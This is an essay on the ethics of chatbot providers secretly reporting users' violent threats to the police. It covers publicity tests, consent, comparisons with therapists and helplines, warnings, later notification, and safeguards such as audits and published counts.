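The usual reasons for not telling someone they have been reported are that a dangerous person might act sooner, hide the evidence or take revenge. These are reasons not to tell a particular person at a particular time, but they hardly excuse a provider for letting everyone else believe that nobody can read their chats.

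### Could the provider announce its policy?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. He meant principles "which I cannot divulge without at once defeating my purpose".

A provider could announce that its staff read flagged chats about violence and call the police if they expect an attack soon, and OpenAI has announced roughly this. Some dangerous users would leave, but the policy would still work on the rest. If a provider instead lets users think their chats are private so that they'll reveal more, it can't announce this, because the policy works only on people who haven't heard of it.

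Kant's test applies to principles, so it doesn't rule out every secret act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a state that plans an operation against a local mafia. The operation isn't unjust just because announcing its date would make it useless. Similarly, a provider can report a user without telling them while stating publicly that it reports some users.

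A provider could pass this test by describing its policy so vaguely that nobody would object. "We act to keep people safe" sounds fine even if the provider reports every joke about a boss. A provider with no real competitors could pass even with a harsh policy, because announcing it would lose few customers. Kant similarly thought a ruler with irresistible power could safely announce that he would put rebels to death. But Kant meant the test only to expose wrong principles, so passing it doesn't make a policy right.

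The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, disagreed with Kant. He thought that secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that people who believed this should keep that belief fairly quiet too. A provider could reason that hidden monitoring catches more killers, so it should conceal both the monitoring and this reasoning. Hidden monitoring might save lives if nobody found out, but prosecutions and news stories reveal it, and users then have reason to doubt everything else the company has told them about privacy.

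The American philosopher John Rawls thought moral rules should be suitable for everyone to know. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) defends this requirement against two critics and argues that people should be able to use moral rules to justify their behaviour to others. A provider that had reported a user could tell them, "We thought from your messages that you might kill her within days." The user might dispute this but could understand it. "Our terms let us share your data" wouldn't justify the report to a user who wanted to know why the police had come.

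### Would a published threshold help dangerous users?

Someone who knows that naming a victim, a weapon and a date can lead to a referral may leave those details out. But a provider can publish its general criteria without revealing how it detects messages that meet them. Cheon and colleagues don't ask companies to disclose the detection algorithm, only which facts decide a referral, such as the target, means, timing and preparation, and when they make exceptions.

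Users who leave out a detail to avoid being reported may be reported anyway, since OpenAI can refer users to the police even if they never state a target, means or time. Hiding a plan also makes the chatbot less useful for planning, because the user can't ask for help with it.

The objection is stronger when the published rule is very exact. If a provider announced that it never reports anyone who hasn't yet bought a weapon, a user could deny having one. So it makes sense to publish the factors but not a formula for combining them. The public would then know roughly what leads to a referral, though a user with an unusual case still couldn't predict the decision.

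The philosopher David Luban, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests refining Kant's test. If a policy would fail once people knew about it, that counts against the policy only if they would frustrate it for morally justifiable reasons. A woman who moves to another service because she doesn't want strangers reading about her marriage has such a reason, but a would-be killer who learns of the policy and hides a plan does not. A provider that hides its monitoring because it fears losing customers like her therefore has a worse excuse than one that fears tipping off murderers.

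### Who do users think is reading?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, the theory behind Cheon and colleagues' five stages. Under this theory, a provider needs a separate justification for letting a reviewer read the ex-partner message, even though the user has already shared it with the chatbot.

Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a provider should use a chat only to reply to the user, and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this principle is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. They accept scanning and review to prevent abuse, but only if the provider discloses their scope and standards.

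The former partner also has an interest in what happens to the message, because much of it is about her. She never agreed to let a chatbot company store an account of her private life. But if the user is dangerous, she would probably want the company to read it.

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as accepting that another person could harm us while not expecting them to. Users who confide in a chatbot knowing that staff may read their chats have accepted a risk, unlike users who think nobody can read them. Baier also thought that healthy trust should survive if each side learned what the other was relying on. Users can learn without harm that a provider relies on them finding its chatbot helpful, but if it relies on their not knowing about the reviewers, their trust will probably end when they find out.

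A friendly chatbot can make this kind of mistake more likely. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health. It also mentions a Character.AI chatbot named "Licensed trauma therapist". Someone talking to that chatbot could reasonably expect it to follow a therapist's confidentiality rules.

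Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that companies build their interfaces to invite confidences, although a chat is legally an ordinary record without the protection of a conversation in a consulting room. A chatbot can give the wrong impression without writing anything false. For example, a frightened user will probably take "You can tell me anything" to mean that nobody else will hear.

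When a user starts to confide, the provider could explain who may read the chat. A line on the sign-up page is much less useful to someone who joined for help with a spreadsheet and, a year later, is writing about killing somebody. The provider could still keep the chatbot's tone warm. Making chatbots colder would be a bad solution, because people in distress benefit from kindness.

### Is a clause in the terms of service consent?

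People consent to something only if they understand roughly what they are agreeing to and can realistically refuse. Most users click past the terms, so the provider has very little evidence that they understood a clause about the police.

Even users who read all of a company's policies may not know what they have agreed to, or what would happen to the ex-partner message. Cheon and colleagues compared 27 documents from six companies and found that no company explained whether its broad sharing clauses or its narrower safety notices took priority. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy also lets it share information with governments to protect property. Anthropic reserves the right to report information "including but not limited to" what users type and what Claude replies.

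The *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* lists consent and transparency among the concerns about how OpenAI first trained ChatGPT. Using chats or web pages for training is very different from calling the police, but in both cases people may not know what a company is doing with their words.

Users would have more of a choice if they could pick a service that can't read their chats. According to Christakis, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in May 2026 that processes conversations with Meta AI inside hardware the company can't see into. Someone who knows about this mode and still prefers a monitored chatbot has come closer to consenting. But the mode would also hide the chats of someone planning a murder, so Meta couldn't intervene.

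Whether users consent matters less for the referral itself. A friend who heard the user say he was going to kill his former partner tonight wouldn't need his permission to warn her. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that confidentiality rests partly on people's control over personal information and on the promises others make to them, but that it doesn't require silence when an innocent person is in serious danger. The former partner's safety can therefore outweigh even a promise of secrecy, though this doesn't entitle a provider to make a promise it already plans to break.

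A clause in the terms of service about reporting users to the police is better understood as notice than as consent. It can make a report less surprising, but only to users who have seen the clause.

### What do therapists, priests, teachers and helplines tell people beforehand?

People confided in one another about violence long before chatbots existed, and several professions have settled rules about it.

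| Confidant | What people can learn beforehand | What happens after a serious threat to kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American therapist | Confidentiality has limits, which the therapist normally explains at the start | The therapist may, and in many states must, act to protect the victim |
| Catholic priest hearing confession | The priest will never repeat what he hears | He can urge the person to stop or to go to the police, but can't go himself |
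| Schoolteacher in England | A teacher can't promise to keep a child's secret | The teacher tells the school's safeguarding lead, who can involve the police |
| Telephone helpline | Depends on the helpline's published policy | Some helplines may call emergency services, others won't without the caller's agreement |

These confidants disagree about whether to report, but none of them should promise secrecy and then report someone without telling them. The priest keeps his promise even if someone may die. English safeguarding guidance tells school staff never to promise a child that they won't tell anyone about abuse. Some children probably stop talking when they learn that staff can't promise secrecy, but those who continue know that staff may pass on what they say.

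Users benefit from knowing a service's rule on reporting even when they can't change it. In the United States, for example, the 988 crisis line can send emergency services without a caller's agreement if a life is in immediate danger. Trans Lifeline, which is run by and for transgender people, promises not to. A caller who fears the police can choose between them only if they know the difference before they call.

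Therapists' position is the most similar to that of chatbot providers, because they are open about their policy but may act without telling the patient first. Health providers covered by American federal privacy rules must give patients a written notice of how they may share information. Patients can also ask later for a list of certain disclosures, including, according to Cheon and colleagues, those made to prevent a serious threat. A patient who suspects that a therapist called the police can therefore ask. Chatbot users in the United States don't seem to have a similar right.

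A therapist's written notice about the limits of confidentiality is probably less useful than a spoken explanation, since patients sign the notice along with many other forms. When a therapist says "I'd have to act if I thought you were going to hurt someone", the patient has a chance to ask what that means. A chatbot can give a similar explanation in a sentence, as long as it is accurate.

### Should a provider warn someone before reporting them?

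A warning gives harmless users a chance to explain. The user who sent the ex-partner message might reply that they wrote it after three bottles of wine and are ashamed. Warning users also treats them as people who can change their minds, as many angry people can.

A warning can also do serious harm. The user might attack sooner, delete messages or finish the plan on another service. He might also wrongly guess that his former partner had complained about him and go to her house. She would then be in more danger because of a warning she didn't know about.

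The invented example of a million users gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The provider refers 27 people, of whom about seven are dangerous. Suppose it warned all 27 first, that half of the 20 harmless users cleared up the misunderstanding, and that one of the dangerous users hid so well that the referral became useless. Avoiding 10 mistaken referrals would prevent 42.5 units of harm, using the earlier average of 4.25 each. Losing the useful referral would add 100 units of harm if the police could prevent half of the killings by sincere users, but only 4 if they could prevent one in 50.

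On these numbers, the provider should say nothing to the user when the police can do a lot, and warn the user when the police can do very little. The calculation leaves out people who would stop if warned, and attacks that would happen sooner because of a warning. Nobody has measured either effect, and either could easily change the answer.

A California bill takes a middle course for companion chatbots, which offer company or emotional support. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the chatbot would have to warn a user after the first "credible crisis expression". If a second followed within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a person had reviewed what the user wrote. The provider's policy could then include suspending the account or notifying the authorities.

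This gives the user a clear warning and a chance to step back. But a user with a plan could easily evade a fixed period by waiting four days. A pause is also a poor response to the gun message, because it would stop the chatbot from arguing against the killing while the reviewer was still reading.

The chatbot can get some of the benefit of a warning by asking the user what they mean, which lets harmless users explain themselves without hearing anything about the police. However, the answer may also become evidence for a referral. If users think the chat is private, the chatbot is inviting them to incriminate themselves while appearing only to care. Asking without mentioning a possible report is fairer when users have been told that staff may read chats about violence, because they can then decide how to answer.

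In an emergency, the provider should report before telling the user. It has no good reason to warn the author of the gun message about a police visit while the person named in it is still unprotected. If the danger is less immediate and staff are far from making a referral, it is easier to justify reminding the user that people may review the chat.

### When should the user find out?

Silence makes sense while telling the user could endanger someone, but that risk usually ends or at least falls. The police may have visited, a threatened former partner may have moved, or everyone may have agreed that the message was a joke. A harmless user then has good reasons to be told, because the police may still hold the chat and the user's name, and the user can't correct a mistake without knowing about the report.

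Cheon and colleagues would require companies to tell users about the policy in advance, but would merely recommend that companies notify a user after a referral. One of their reasons is that none of the American rules they examined requires a company to contact the user on its own initiative. That reason is weaker outside the United States, because Canada's emergency rule requires written notice. Their other reason is that telling someone too early could defeat the purpose of the referral, but this is a better argument for waiting than for never telling them.

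Cheon and colleagues found that five of the six companies already have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Google promises to tell users about emergency requests later, "if we learn that the emergency has passed". It's strange that none of the five extends this policy to referrals it makes on its own initiative.

American wiretap law is a workable model. A judge must normally have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the tap ends, but can postpone the notice for a good reason. A provider could likewise tell the user about the report after 90 days unless the police, or the person under threat, gave a reason to wait. It would have to record the reason and review it later, so that a delay didn't become permanent because someone forgot to end it.

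Telling the user later is risky too. A stalker who learns in May that the police were watching him in February may blame his former partner and start stalking her again. Officers should therefore speak to her before the provider notifies him, and the notice shouldn't reveal whether she talked to them. In some cases the provider may never be able to tell the user safely.

Reviewers could also be more careful if they know the user will eventually get an explanation. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought publicity made a person decide in advance "what he shall say if called to account for his actions". A reviewer who has to explain a referral may notice that the only evidence is a joke. But people who expect outsiders to read their notes sometimes stop writing things down, so a provider should also require staff to record their doubts.

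### What if the threat is against the provider?

A provider that reports a threat against its own staff is both the possible victim and the judge of how serious the threat is. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic also decided that the police wouldn't see the messages.

Threats against AI companies can be real. Reuters reported in April 2026 that San Francisco police had arrested someone for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and making threats outside OpenAI's offices. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* cites a news report that, days after the San Francisco chat, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Anthropic's staff have the same claim to protection as a former partner whom a user threatens.

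But a company can also mistake hostility for danger. Boguslaw found that Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist to track threats including terrorism, crime and activism. He also reports that the company keeps track of worrying people through what it calls a "person-of-interest process". He doesn't show that it uses Claude chats to identify activists. Still, a Claude user who campaigns against Anthropic can't check whether staff would read an angry remark about the company more suspiciously than one about another business.

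A provider could reduce this bias by hiding the target's name from the first reviewer. If the reviewer wouldn't refer a threat to kill "the head of a company" to the police, learning that the company is their employer shouldn't make the case urgent. An outside reviewer could make the final decision in these cases, or check it the next day if there was no time to wait. Sending the police the actual messages matters even more here, because officers need something to check the victim's account against.

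A company that fears being sued for not reporting a threat has a different conflict of interest, because it may report people it doesn't really think are dangerous. Secrecy makes this less risky for the company, since harmless users can't complain or sue over a report they never hear about. It therefore protects the company in much the same way as legal immunity, and lowers its threshold for reporting.

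If people were told later that they had been reported, providers would again face some consequences for careless reports. Providers might then become too cautious to report real dangers, so the law would still need to protect staff who made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong.

### What safeguards could make silence more acceptable?

If users can't defend themselves when they are referred, somebody else has to check the referral. A reviewer from outside the company could examine a random sample of referrals and dismissed cases every few months. Looking only at referrals would show whether the company reported too many harmless people, but not whether it ignored someone who was planning a murder. These reviews would let more strangers read users' chats, though removing names would help.

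A New York University report proposes requiring chatbot providers to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violent planning, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. People would review threats before a company reported them, and the company would have no general duty to monitor. The requirement to follow the policy matters most, since a provider could otherwise publish a careful threshold for reporting and let staff ignore it.

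Sharing as little as possible with the police limits the harm if a report is mistaken. Cheon and colleagues propose sending only relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user, and requiring officers to go through legal process for anything else. For the ex-partner message, this could mean sending the threat, the earlier chats about the woman and the user's account details, but not a year of questions about his health. The excerpts should also include anything that suggests the user is harmless.

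They also want a judge to review the case separately before the state can use a chat to punish someone for what they wrote in it. The idea comes from American limits on using drug treatment records against patients. Police could still use the chat as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. The review would have made little difference to the Palm Beach man's stalking charge, but a judge would have had to consider whether the Lee County prosecution should go ahead based on the woman's messages to Claude.

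An appeal can get an account restored and a correction sent to the police, though it can't undo a police visit. Someone who has lost a job because officers came to their office shouldn't have to wait six months for a form email. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* calls for deadlines and human review when users complain about harmful replies from a chatbot. Both would also be useful when users appeal a referral to the police, ideally to someone other than the person who made it.

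Published counts would let outsiders see how often this happens. Most state chatbot laws that require procedures for suicidal users also require companies to report or publish total referral figures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. The Forum warns that these figures may be inaccurate because models miss users who express suicidal thoughts indirectly. Counts of violent remarks would likewise omit any threats the provider failed to notice.

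Besides the total numbers of chats read and users referred, a provider could publish how many of those users had threatened the provider itself and how many referrals it later withdrew. It should also publish how many users still hadn't heard about their referral a year later. If that number kept growing, the provider would have to explain why it was still treating so many old cases as emergencies.
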